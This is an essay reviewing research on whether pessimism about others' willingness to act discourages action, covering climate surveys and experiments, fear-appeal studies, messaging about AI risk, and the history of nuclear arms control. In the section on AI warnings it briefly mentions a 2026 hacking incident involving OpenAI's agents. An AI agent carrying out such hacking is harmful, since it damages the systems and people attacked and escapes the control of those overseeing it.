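If people hold back because they misjudge others, correcting the error should make them do more. In the global survey, for each percentage point higher a person's guess about others was, the probability that she was willing to contribute herself was 0.46 points higher. If the guesses caused the willingness, closing the 26-point gap would raise willingness by about 12 points. But willingness may instead shape the guesses, since generous people may assume that others are like them, and only an experiment can show which explanation is right.

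Andre and colleagues ran an experiment with 6,000 American adults in April 2021. They told a random third that 62% of Americans try to fight global warming, told another third that 79% think Americans should try, and gave the rest no figure. Everyone then divided $450 as before. The first message raised the average donation by $12 (4.7%) and the second by $16 (6.3%). Support for climate policies rose by 0.09 and 0.07 standard deviations respectively, enough to move a person from the exact middle of the sample past only about 3% or 4% of the others. Neither message had a statistically significant effect on willingness to protest, volunteer or contact officials.

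The increase in donations came mostly from people who had guessed too low, as we would expect if the correction caused it. The first message also had a larger effect on people who doubted that humans cause climate change, raising their donations by $39. The researchers measured these effects within minutes of the message, and they accept that the effect of a single message may fade.

Later experiments have been less encouraging. Geiger and colleagues told half of their participants the true share of people in their country who believe that humans contribute to climate change. Among participants who believed this themselves, the message had no effect on their willingness to change their lifestyle, the priority they wanted their government to give to the climate, or whether they thought their fellow citizens could together prevent the harm from climate change (collective efficacy). Their willingness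 to express an opinion to strangers rose by 0.05 standard deviations, with a 90% credible interval from −0.02 to 0.11, so even that effect is uncertain.

In a follow-up study in Brazil, people who saw the message gave estimates about 11 points higher than people who didn't, so it did not fail simply because people overlooked it. It more likely failed because Geiger and colleagues told participants what others *believe* about the climate, while Andre and colleagues told theirs what others do or think people should do. Someone can learn that her neighbours accept the science and still expect them to leave the work to her. But Geiger and colleagues also point to a 63-country experiment in which telling people that most others see climate change as a global emergency had no effect on any climate outcome the message was not directly about.

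*Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies* (Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite, 2026) tested the effect of correcting people's beliefs about others' support for a carbon tax. The correction had no effect on donations by people who had underestimated that support, and those who had overestimated it gave less. However, participants became more willing to attend discussions of climate policy with their peers, as measured by the smallest payment they would accept to attend. In *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, corrections had some effect on people's stated willingness to donate but none on their actual donations.

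Corrections therefore seem to make people a little more willing to talk, at least in two of these studies, but only Andre and colleagues found that they raised donations, and by much less than the 12 points the correlation implied. This small effect doesn't refute conditional cooperation, because a message may change a person's expectations too little to make contributing seem worthwhile. Accuracy also carries a risk, because people overestimate how many others make costly efforts, and an honest campaign would have to tell them that fewer people contribute than they thought.

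### What people think others think about AI

Researchers have published very little, if anything, on whether people misjudge each other's views about AI, and have mostly asked respondents for their own opinions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for instance, examines how Americans' trust and perception of risk relate to their support for regulating AI, but not what they think other Americans want. So nobody can say whether the majority who told pollsters in 2026 that AI was developing too fast knew that most people agreed with them.

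A study that asked only about this majority view would probably find that people underestimate how common it is, but that would show little about AI, because people underestimate most large majorities. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* notes that people tend to underestimate support for popular gun controls and overestimate support for political violence, as they would if their guesses were pulled towards 50%. Researchers would learn more if they also asked about a rare view, such as the belief that AI is developing too slowly, and about something people had done, such as writing to a legislator about AI. If respondents guessed too low for the majority view and too high for the other two, their errors would reflect only a general difficulty with estimating percentages. If the average guess for the majority view were well below 50%, as it was for a carbon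 tax, that would be better evidence of pluralistic ignorance about AI.

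## Whether the belief stops people from acting

Someone who thinks other people won't change may decide that there is no point in trying, or that somebody has to start. Two American surveys from 2013 provide the most direct evidence on which reaction is more common, although they are again about climate change.

In April 2013, researchers working with the Yale and George Mason climate surveys asked 674 adults who accepted that the planet was warming what, if anything, made them doubtful that global warming could be reduced. The question was open-ended, and about 470 replied. The most common reason was other people's lack of concern (25%), with replies such as "People just don't want to change". Greed and money came next (18%), followed by politics (10%), nature or God (10%), poor international cooperation (6%) and the belief that it was too late (6%). In about 59% of the replies, respondents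 therefore blamed what people want or do, while in 16% they said that the problem was beyond human control or that time had run out.

Asking people for their doubts will prompt even fairly hopeful people to think of some, so these figures don't show how much those doubts mattered to them. The researchers also asked what made people hopeful. The most common reply was "nothing" or something like it (17%). The hopes people did mention, like their doubts, were mostly about other people, with 16% mentioning others' efforts and 15% mentioning growing awareness.

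### Doubt that people will, and doubt that they can

In December 2013 the researchers turned these replies into statements and asked a new national sample how strongly they agreed with them. The survey measured two kinds of doubt and two kinds of hope. Constructive doubt means doubting that people will do enough while believing that they could. One of the four statements used to measure it was that most people are unwilling to take individual action. Fatalistic doubt means doubting that anything people do could matter, and its statements included "you can't fight Mother Nature" and "already too late". Constructive hope is hope that people will solve the problem, and false hope is hope that nature or something else will solve it for them.

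The researchers then compared the answers of 1,310 people with their support for six climate policies and their willingness to take political action, such as signing a petition or writing to officials.

| Scale | Policy support | Intention to act politically |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | +0.20 | +0.17 |
| Constructive doubt | +0.14 | +0.09 |
| False hope | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Fatalistic doubt | −0.25 | −0.29 |

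These are standardised regression coefficients. The +0.14 means that, among people with the same scores on the other three scales, those who are one standard deviation higher on constructive doubt are on average 0.14 standard deviations higher on support for the policies. That is less than a tenth of a point on the four-point scale for policy support. The −0.25 for fatalistic doubt means support is about a sixth of a point lower. Together, the four scales account for 28% of the variation in policy support and 26% of the variation in intentions, so most of the differences between people have other causes.

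People who doubted their neighbours were therefore slightly more willing to act than people who didn't, which is some evidence against the idea that the unwillingness belief makes people give up. But constructive doubt is not quite the same as that belief, because someone can agree that most people won't act individually and still expect a law or a new technology to solve the problem.

Constructive hope was more strongly associated with political intentions among people who also had more constructive doubt. When the researchers allowed the effect of each to depend on the other, the coefficients were 0.15 for hope, 0.11 for doubt and 0.12 for their interaction. For a person with average doubt, an extra standard deviation of hope goes with 0.15 more intention to act. The figure is about 0.27 (0.15 + 0.12) for someone whose doubt is one standard deviation above average, and only about 0.03 (0.15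 − 0.12) for someone whose doubt is one below. Similarly, among people whose hope is one standard deviation below average, more doubt about others makes almost no difference to their intentions (0.11 − 0.12).

A person who holds the full unwillingness belief expects humanity to fail, so she would reject hopeful statements such as "Humanity will rise to the occasion". If she is one standard deviation above average in constructive doubt and one below average in constructive hope, her predicted intention to act is about 0.16 standard deviations below average (−0.15 + 0.11 − 0.12). For someone who is one standard deviation above average in fatalistic doubt and average in everything else, it is 0.25 below. I calculated this from the published coefficients, and the researchers did not test it separately. It suggests that doubt motivates people who think success is still possible, and that people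 who have ruled it out are a little less inclined to act than average.

The researchers also didn't put these questions to 198 people who were very or extremely sure that global warming isn't happening, and they dropped another 149 who had skipped too many questions. Those 149 scored higher on fatalistic doubt than the people who were kept, so the sample probably contains too few fatalists. It does contain milder sceptics, who can score high on fatalism without despairing. Someone who thinks the climate is changing naturally will agree that you can't fight Mother Nature and will see little reason to regulate carbon dioxide. Fatalistic doubt was closely associated with false hope (a correlation of 0.64), as we would expect if both partly measured scepticism. The figures of −0.25 and −0.29 may therefore exaggerate how much despair discourages people.

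Correlations also can't show which came first. Activism could cause constructive doubt, since someone who collects signatures finds out how many people refuse to sign. Opposition to carbon taxes could come before fatalism, because someone who dislikes the taxes may welcome the thought that nothing would help. Strong concern about the climate could also make people both more active and more aware of how little others do. The results were similar when the researchers adjusted for gender, age, education and political ideology, but this doesn't show what caused what.

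### Fear and the sense that something can be done

In 1992, long before these surveys, the communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model, a theory of when frightening people works. In this model, a person who hears a warning first judges how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If she thinks the threat is minor, she ignores the warning. If it frightens her, she considers whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether she can do it (self-efficacy). When she is confident of both, she acts to reduce the danger (danger control). When she isn't, she tries to reduce her fear instead (fear control), by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or resenting the person who raised it.

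Witte's model fits a smoker who hears about lung cancer, because quitting protects him whatever other smokers do. It is harder to apply to the households around the polluted lake, because one household's filter won't make the water clean if the neighbours refuse to install theirs. To feel able to reduce the danger, a household also needs collective efficacy, the belief that the neighbours can succeed by acting together. If Witte's reasoning extends to shared dangers, the belief that people will never change should push frightened people towards controlling their fear, for instance through denial, instead of reducing the danger.

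*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of a group past about 11% of the others. Messages worked better when they also told people what they could do, as Witte's model predicts. But the researchers found no conditions under which fear backfired, although the model predicts that it should when people are frightened and see no remedy. A sense of efficacy seems to make frightening messages more effective, but it doesn't seem to be strictly necessary.

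Some researchers still disagree about whether frightening messages change behaviour. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which opponents of these messages argue that they provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. However, *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* cites a meta-analysis of health messages based on Witte's model that found positive effects on behaviour. Some studies reviewed in *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* find that persuasion rises steadily with fear, while others find a curved relationship.

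Researchers also measure what people do much less often than what they say. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that adding a frightening message to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

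This research is good evidence against the idea that fear usually stops people from acting. But most of it concerns personal health, so it is weaker evidence about people who fear a shared danger and expect everyone else to ignore it.

### Gloomy messages about the climate

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short exercises or to a control group that read a literary passage. One exercise used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort.

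The researchers measured effort with a dull task. Participants searched pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed, up to eight pages.

The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1%, the largest gain of any exercise. Participants could share a practical tip about eating less meat and dairy, so the message didn't put them off the idea that something could be done. However, it reduced the number of trees they planted, and it lowered policy support among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate. Whether gloom appears to encourage or discourage action therefore depends on which outcome is measured.

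The fall in tree planting may mean that gloom makes people give up, and Vlasceanu and colleagues mention learned helplessness as a possible explanation. But three other exercises also seemed to reduce tree planting, including an appeal to work together and a letter to a member of a future generation, neither of which is especially gloomy. The exercises that reduced it also took the longest, and the tree task came last, so some participants may have lost patience. Lost patience can't be the whole explanation, because some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for the time taken.

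None of the effects on belief or policy support was large. The letter-writing exercise raised policy support the most, by 2.6% across the whole sample. A message about effective collective action also raised support among people with moderate to high initial belief, which fits the idea that collective efficacy matters. The letter's effect may not carry over to similar messages. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), participants read letters instead of writing them. The study assigned 1,654 people to read either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from an imaginary person or child in the future. The letters did not raise policy support or willingness to donate compared with the report.

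Optimism can discourage people too. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016), the psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding reported that a message about progress in reducing emissions weakened people's motivation to help. People who hear that a problem is shrinking may worry less about it, and worry helps motivate them to act.

These experiments are more relevant to the question than the health research, but the gloomy message in the 63-country study was about the climate, not human nature. A person who reads that the seas will rise can conclude that people must change quickly, but hearing that people will never change could have quite a different effect.

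### Warnings about AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling people that humanity could control AI but won't affects what they later do. The available experiments have tested warnings about extinction or lost jobs. Scholars discuss the idea that AI is inevitable. *How to be 'anti-AI' in the 21st century* (2025), for example, calls AI "seemingly inevitable, yet open to contestation" and describes an overwhelming sense that there is no alternative. But it is a debate piece, and doesn't measure whether that sense stops anyone from resisting.

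#### Extinction

Warnings of extinction make people think the danger is greater. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines describing AI as a threat to humanity. In the two experiments that used a five-point scale, these headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. They did not consistently reduce concern about more immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried people more throughout. The published analysis covers only how people saw the risks, so it doesn't show whether the headlines changed what they did. A higher estimate of the danger is also different from fatalism, since a person can rate the risk as high because she expects nobody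 to prevent it, and then decide to try.

Campaigners have more doubts about extinction as a theme. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children performed best. They offer three explanations: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they struggle to engage with a danger that has no connection to their own experience. The first resembles Witte's fear control, but the other two have nothing to do with despair. Coming last among several themes also doesn't mean that the extinction message discouraged people, because it may still have been better than no message. (The team works for advocacy, campaign and policy organisations, so it has an interest in which messages work, though not an obvious interest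 in this particular answer.)

Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that disbelief is a bigger obstacle than despair. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which participants reacted to scripts about AI. The first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second described that summer's hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. Many participants were horrified and now found the catastrophic risks plausible. If despair had been the problem, a vivid account of a real incident should have made the message less effective. But the consultants also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are too small to show how the wider public would react.

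Some participants doubted whether anyone would enforce the rules but still wanted them. Liberals worried that companies would flout regulations, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men thought nothing would make China restrain itself, yet most of them supported a binding international agreement.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, an informal experiment published on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a frightening story may even improve people's expectations of others. Some participants read a scenario in which AI led to a crisis and were asked whether they would authorise a military strike. They put the chance that the United States and China would agree a robust pause in AI development within a hundred years at 19%, compared with 13% among people who hadn't read the scenario. The combined result for four such questions was only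 just statistically significant (*p* = 0.040), so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the result.

#### Jobs

Researchers have done more to measure the political effects of warnings about jobs than those of more dramatic warnings. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read either no statement or a statement by an invented politician who was pessimistic, optimistic or balanced about AI and automation. The table shows the effect of each statement in percentage points, compared with reading none.

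| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant effect |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic statement made people want more government action and left their willingness to sign unchanged, while the other two statements reduced it. However, the pessimistic statement also promised policies to protect workers. A politician who said that jobs would disappear and nobody would do anything about it might get a different response. The effects on policy preferences had vanished when 2,991 of the participants answered a follow-up survey a couple of months later. The study is a discussion paper and may not have been peer reviewed.

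It also shows that stated intentions are a poor guide to action. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign one of the petitions, but only about 3% did. Some probably didn't sign because following a link at the end of a survey was inconvenient. Still, the 2013 climate survey measured the same kind of intention, so the links it found between doubt and political action may not hold for what people actually do.

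Attitudes are also an unreliable guide to whether people will act. In the first experiment in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points. Across the experiments, the effects on attitudes and on signing were uncorrelated, so a message that changes people's minds may not get them to act.

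Other research on job losses is less encouraging. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told people that transformative AI would arrive at dates from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried but didn't significantly change their views on government safety nets. ScienceBlog reports research in which people who believed that AI destroys jobs were less satisfied with democracy and less involved in civic life. The correlation may arise because pessimism leads people to withdraw, or because people who already felt ignored by politics were more likely to expect the worst from AI.

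### Acting without expecting to win

Self-interest can give people a reason to act even when they expect to fail, although much of the worry about pessimism assumes that people act only when they think they will succeed. Suppose a campaign has a 5% chance of success without a particular volunteer and a 6% chance with her. If she values success at *V* and the burden of volunteering at *c*, she gains by joining when 0.01*V* is greater than *c*. The same is true if the two figures are 60% and 61%. Her reason to join depends on how much difference she makes, and a person who expects the campaign to fail may still think she makes some. The unwillingness belief leaves this reason in place, but the impossibility belief removes it by implying that she makes no difference.

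People also protest for reasons unrelated to their chances of success. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined 182 results from earlier research. People were more likely to take collective action when they felt their group had suffered an injustice, thought the group could achieve something together, or identified with the group. Each had a medium-sized effect even when the researchers accounted for the other two. In the paper's model, identifying with a group directly motivates people to act, and also makes them angrier about injustice and more confident in the group. Losing confidence should therefore reduce protest, but anger and loyalty can keep some of it going.

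The researchers behind the 2013 surveys also discuss interviews at a climate march. Some marchers said they had no hope and had come out of duty or responsibility. Others said they had felt hopeless until they arrived and saw how many people had turned up. The interviews included only people who had decided to march, so they missed anyone whose hopelessness had kept them at home.

Doubt about others can even encourage people to take part. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), the economists Cantoni, Yang, Yuchtman and Zhang asked students in Hong Kong how many of their fellow students they expected at a pro-democracy march in 2016, then told a randomly chosen group of them how many planned to go. Students who learned that their guess was too low became less likely to march, and those who had guessed too high became more likely to. This is the opposite of conditional cooperation. Perhaps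 students thought their presence would matter less in a bigger crowd, or were content to let others go. One march in one city can't show how common this effect is, but it does show that telling people others are willing to act won't always increase turnout.

Hopelessness may also affect the kind of action people choose. Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Radical Group Behavior*, surveyed student protesters in Germany and Muslims in India and Britain. People who believed their group could achieve its aims were more inclined to join conventional protests, such as demonstrations. People who doubted it were more inclined to support or take part in actions that break society's rules, in some cases violent ones. These are correlations again, and breaking the rules may itself make conventional success seem unlikely. But they suggest that people who have lost faith in ordinary politics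 may still act.

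## Nuclear weapons: arms race, public protest and treaties

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell 83%, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a tally that the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Anyone who said in 1986 that governments would never give up weapons they had already built was wrong. But governments had spent four decades building up to that peak, and they added tens of thousands of warheads after signing their first nuclear treaties. The number of usable warheads is now rising again.

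### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States had nine atomic bombs and no other country had any. That month the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production, from uranium mining onwards, and could inspect any country. Once these controls worked, the United States would destroy its bombs. No country could veto punishment for violations.

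The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, in which countries would destroy their bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to open their territory and abandon their bomb project while the Americans were still armed. The Americans, under the Soviet proposal, would have disarmed with no way to check whether anyone else was building a bomb. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviets could veto it in the Security Council, and they tested their own bomb in 1949.

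This failure fits the unwillingness belief well. Both governments understood the danger, and each preferred an arms race to the risk that the other would cheat. The public didn't push them towards a bargain either. After the war, most Americans told pollsters that their country should keep the secret of the bomb to itself.

### Fallout and the test ban

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and the explosion was more than twice as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. Tens of millions of Japanese people signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

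Fallout from nuclear tests made the danger of nuclear weapons personal. The strontium-90 in fallout behaves like calcium, so it passed from grass to cows to milk and into children's bones. Scientists in St Louis asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth, and reported in 1961 that strontium-90 levels in the teeth had been rising. That November, about 50,000 women marched in 60 American cities to demand that governments stop the tests, because families could do little to protect themselves from fallout on their own.

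In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because the two superpowers couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. Protesters had kept nuclear testing a political issue for years, but opinion also followed the president. According to the pollster Louis Harris, unqualified support for a test ban rose from about half of Americans in July 1963 to about four in five in September, while Kennedy and a citizens' committee campaigned for the treaty. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

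The three countries stopped testing in the atmosphere. France continued until 1974 and China until 1980, but the level of radioactive carbon in the air soon began to fall. By that measure the treaty changed behaviour within a few years. It did not slow the arms race, because the superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more of them after 1963 than before. The treaty had cut the fallout that contaminated milk, and the protest movement shrank.

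### A crisis and a direct line

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made both leaders more willing to sign. After American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, Kennedy blockaded the island, and for nearly two weeks the two countries were close to war. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

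During the Cuban missile crisis, a long message from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow, the "hotline", which opened that August. Public pressure played almost no part in the decision. Neither side had to give up any weapons or could gain by refusing, so neither was tempted to leave the burden to the other. Governments can evidently change quickly after a fright if the remedy requires little sacrifice and benefits everyone, but most arms control is harder to achieve.

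### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In March 1963 Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Nine countries have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is the main institution for preventing that spread. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a bomb by 1967 promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Ireland had started pressing for such a treaty in 1958, and diplomats did most of the work without a mass movement behind them.

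Kennedy was describing a possibility, so the low number of nuclear-armed countries today doesn't prove that the treaty worked. The United States promised to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany, which gave them less reason to build bombs, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their programmes. Still, several countries gave up nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia.

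Israel, India and Pakistan built nuclear weapons and never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The superpowers did not disarm either. The world had roughly 40,000 warheads when the treaty opened for signature, and the total rose by about three-quarters over the next 18 years.

Part of that growth took place under an arms control agreement. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union capped the number of their long-range missile launchers but not of warheads on each missile. Both then fitted several warheads to individual missiles, which was legal and made their arsenals much larger. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of 1979, the US Senate did not approve a follow-up agreement.

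### The freeze campaign

By then several American peace groups were asking the United States to stop making nuclear weapons, whether or not the Soviet Union did. Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told them in December 1979 that most Americans would agree if both countries had to stop. Her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, in effect appealed to conditional cooperators by proposing that both superpowers freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons.

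Activists in western Massachusetts put a nuclear freeze on local ballots that November. One organiser said in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* that these advisory votes gave the campaign "a marvelous tool for educating people". The freeze won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted, according to the historian Wittner in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Ronald Reagan, who opposed a freeze, won the presidency on the same day. The freeze carried 30 of the 33 towns that Reagan won, according to Maar in *A Force to be Reckoned With*. Together, the two counts imply that it also carried all 29 towns he lost.

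The campaign then spread across the country. The table uses Wittner's figures.

| Vote on the freeze | Places voting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | 62 towns in western Massachusetts | 59 in favour |
| March 1982 | 180 Vermont town meetings | 159 in favour |
| Autumn 1982 | 10 states | 9 in favour |
| Autumn 1982 | District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties | All but 3 in favour |

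About 18 million people voted on the nuclear freeze in autumn 1982, and 60% of them supported it, according to the campaign group NukeWatch. Arizona was the only state to vote against it. On 12 June that year, a crowd had marched from the United Nations to Central Park in New York. Macmillan's *Calling to Halt* puts the crowd at about 750,000, while NukeWatch puts it at a million. By either estimate, it was the largest political rally the United States had seen.

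Support for a freeze was even higher in polls than on the ballots. Wittner cites five polls from 1983 in which an average of 72% favoured a freeze and 20% opposed it, almost unchanged from the year before. A Gallup poll cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement* (1982) found that more than three-quarters of Americans wanted to go further and have both superpowers cut their arsenals by half.

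But the votes on a nuclear freeze were advisory, so voting yes required no sacrifice, and many supporters cared more about other things. A week before the 1982 elections, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* described the economy as the most discussed issue of the campaign. In a Newsweek poll that March, 43% of Americans had never heard of the freeze campaign. The House of Representatives rejected an immediate freeze by two votes in 1982 and passed a resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected a similar one. Maar argues that politicians used the idea's popularity to win elections and then weakened it. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won 49 of the 50 states that year.

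Reagan never negotiated a freeze. The day after that election, an observer could reasonably have called the freeze campaign a failure and taken it as evidence that the public is willing but institutions are not.

### Who should get the credit for the INF Treaty

Three years later, in December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. They agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, and inspectors from each side had checked the other's work. This was a dated and measured change in the behaviour of two rival states. (The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it.)

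Wittner gives much of the credit to protest. Members of Reagan's administration had talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. In April 1982, soon after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying in public that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". White House papers show that his staff took the movement seriously. Maar quotes the national security adviser, William Clark, who wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". Staff set up a group to oppose the campaign, and one aide argued for adopting the language of a freeze to win over the campaign's supporters.

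These papers are strong evidence that protest changed the Reagan administration's rhetoric, but weaker evidence that it changed Reagan's goals, since the administration may have adopted its critics' language only to weaken them. The memoirs of George Shultz, his secretary of state, provide better evidence. In autumn 1983, Reagan told Shultz that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. But this remark is also consistent with the view of Paul Lettow and other historians that Reagan was a sincere abolitionist, and they would expect him to have pursued abolition without the protesters.

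People who credit military strength for the 1987 treaty start with Reagan's offer in November 1981 that NATO would not deploy new American medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The Soviets refused, and NATO began deploying the missiles in late 1983 despite enormous demonstrations. The deployment gave NATO something to trade, and the treaty closely resembled Reagan's offer. A freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet missiles in place with no American equivalents to bargain away. However, according to the historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Maar cites, most observers in 1981 saw the offer as a way to stall arms control. The deployment also made the Soviets walk out of the talks.

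The timing points most clearly to the change of leadership in Moscow. Neither the protests nor the new American missiles produced a treaty under Gorbachev's predecessors. After he took power in March 1985, he accepted terms that required his country to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and in 1987 he dropped his demand that Reagan limit missile defence first. Wittner replies that the protesters had influenced Gorbachev too. Gorbachev met their leaders often, and said in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar movements. That statement may have been flattery, but he had also temporarily and unilaterally stopped Soviet nuclear tests, as they had asked, despite the military disadvantage.

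It is hard to imagine a treaty in 1987 without Gorbachev, and protest probably made Reagan readier to negotiate with him. With only one case, historians can't measure how much each contributed. Most of the fall in warhead numbers came in the 1990s, after the protests had ended. President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed START I, which cut long-range weapons, in July 1991. That autumn, as the Soviet Union fell apart, each announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range weapons without waiting for a treaty.

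### People who expect a nuclear war

Expecting a nuclear war could make people think arms control is pointless, or make them want it more. YouGov's *Most Democrats and one third of Republicans think its likely* describes a survey of 1,148 American citizens in late 2025. It found that 46% thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, and that 49% approved of cutting the number of American nuclear weapons while 25% disapproved.

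YouGov didn't publish how the people who expected war answered the question about cuts, but the figures for each party limit how many could have both expected war and wanted cuts. Among Democrats, 57% expected war and 66% wanted cuts, so at least 23% must have said both, which is at least two in five of those who expected war. Among Republicans, 37% expected war and 31% wanted cuts, so anywhere from none to 31% could have said both.

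When asked about disarmament in general, 68% of the whole sample thought that countries with nuclear weapons should get rid of them, either together or regardless of what others do. At least 14% of the sample therefore both expected a war and wanted disarmament, which is about three in ten of those who expected a war.

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect war and also more likely to want cuts. If expecting war made people give up, Democrats should have been less likely to want cuts. But distrust of the president may explain both answers, since 88% of Democrats had little or no confidence in Donald Trump's decisions about nuclear weapons. Expecting war also isn't quite the same as thinking that people will never change, because someone may fear an accident or a single reckless leader.

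The answers on disarmament fit conditional cooperation well. Most of that 68% (56% of the sample) said that countries should give up their nuclear weapons only if all of them do, and 12% wanted them to disarm regardless. The 56% are open to disarmament but lack confidence in other countries.

In a 1987 review for *American Psychologist*, Susan Fiske concluded that most Americans supported a mutual nuclear freeze but did nothing about it. Activists differed partly in feeling more able to influence politics.

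### Why nobody has used one since 1945

The standard explanation is deterrence. A government has a good reason not to strike if it expects retaliation to destroy its own cities, especially if the other side keeps some of its missiles on submarines that a first strike can't reach. Deterrence requires only fear, not a change in human nature, and it explains fairly well why the United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other.

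Deterrence does not easily explain why nuclear states have fought countries that couldn't retaliate in kind without using nuclear weapons, even when they lost, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a moral rule against using nuclear weapons developed after 1945 and made their use nearly unthinkable. She compared American decisions in the Second World War, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. Officials showed little hesitation in 1945. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons, which suggests that it already constrained them. By 1991, American leaders hardly considered nuclear use. Tannenwald gives antinuclear movements part of the credit for the taboo. If she is right,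 counting treaties and warheads understates the effect of protest.

Sceptics answer that leaders had practical reasons for restraint, such as a shortage of suitable targets in Vietnam, the risk that China or the Soviet Union would join in, and the fear of setting a precedent. They can also cite *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), in which the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran. About 60% approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians if it saved the lives of 20,000 American soldiers.

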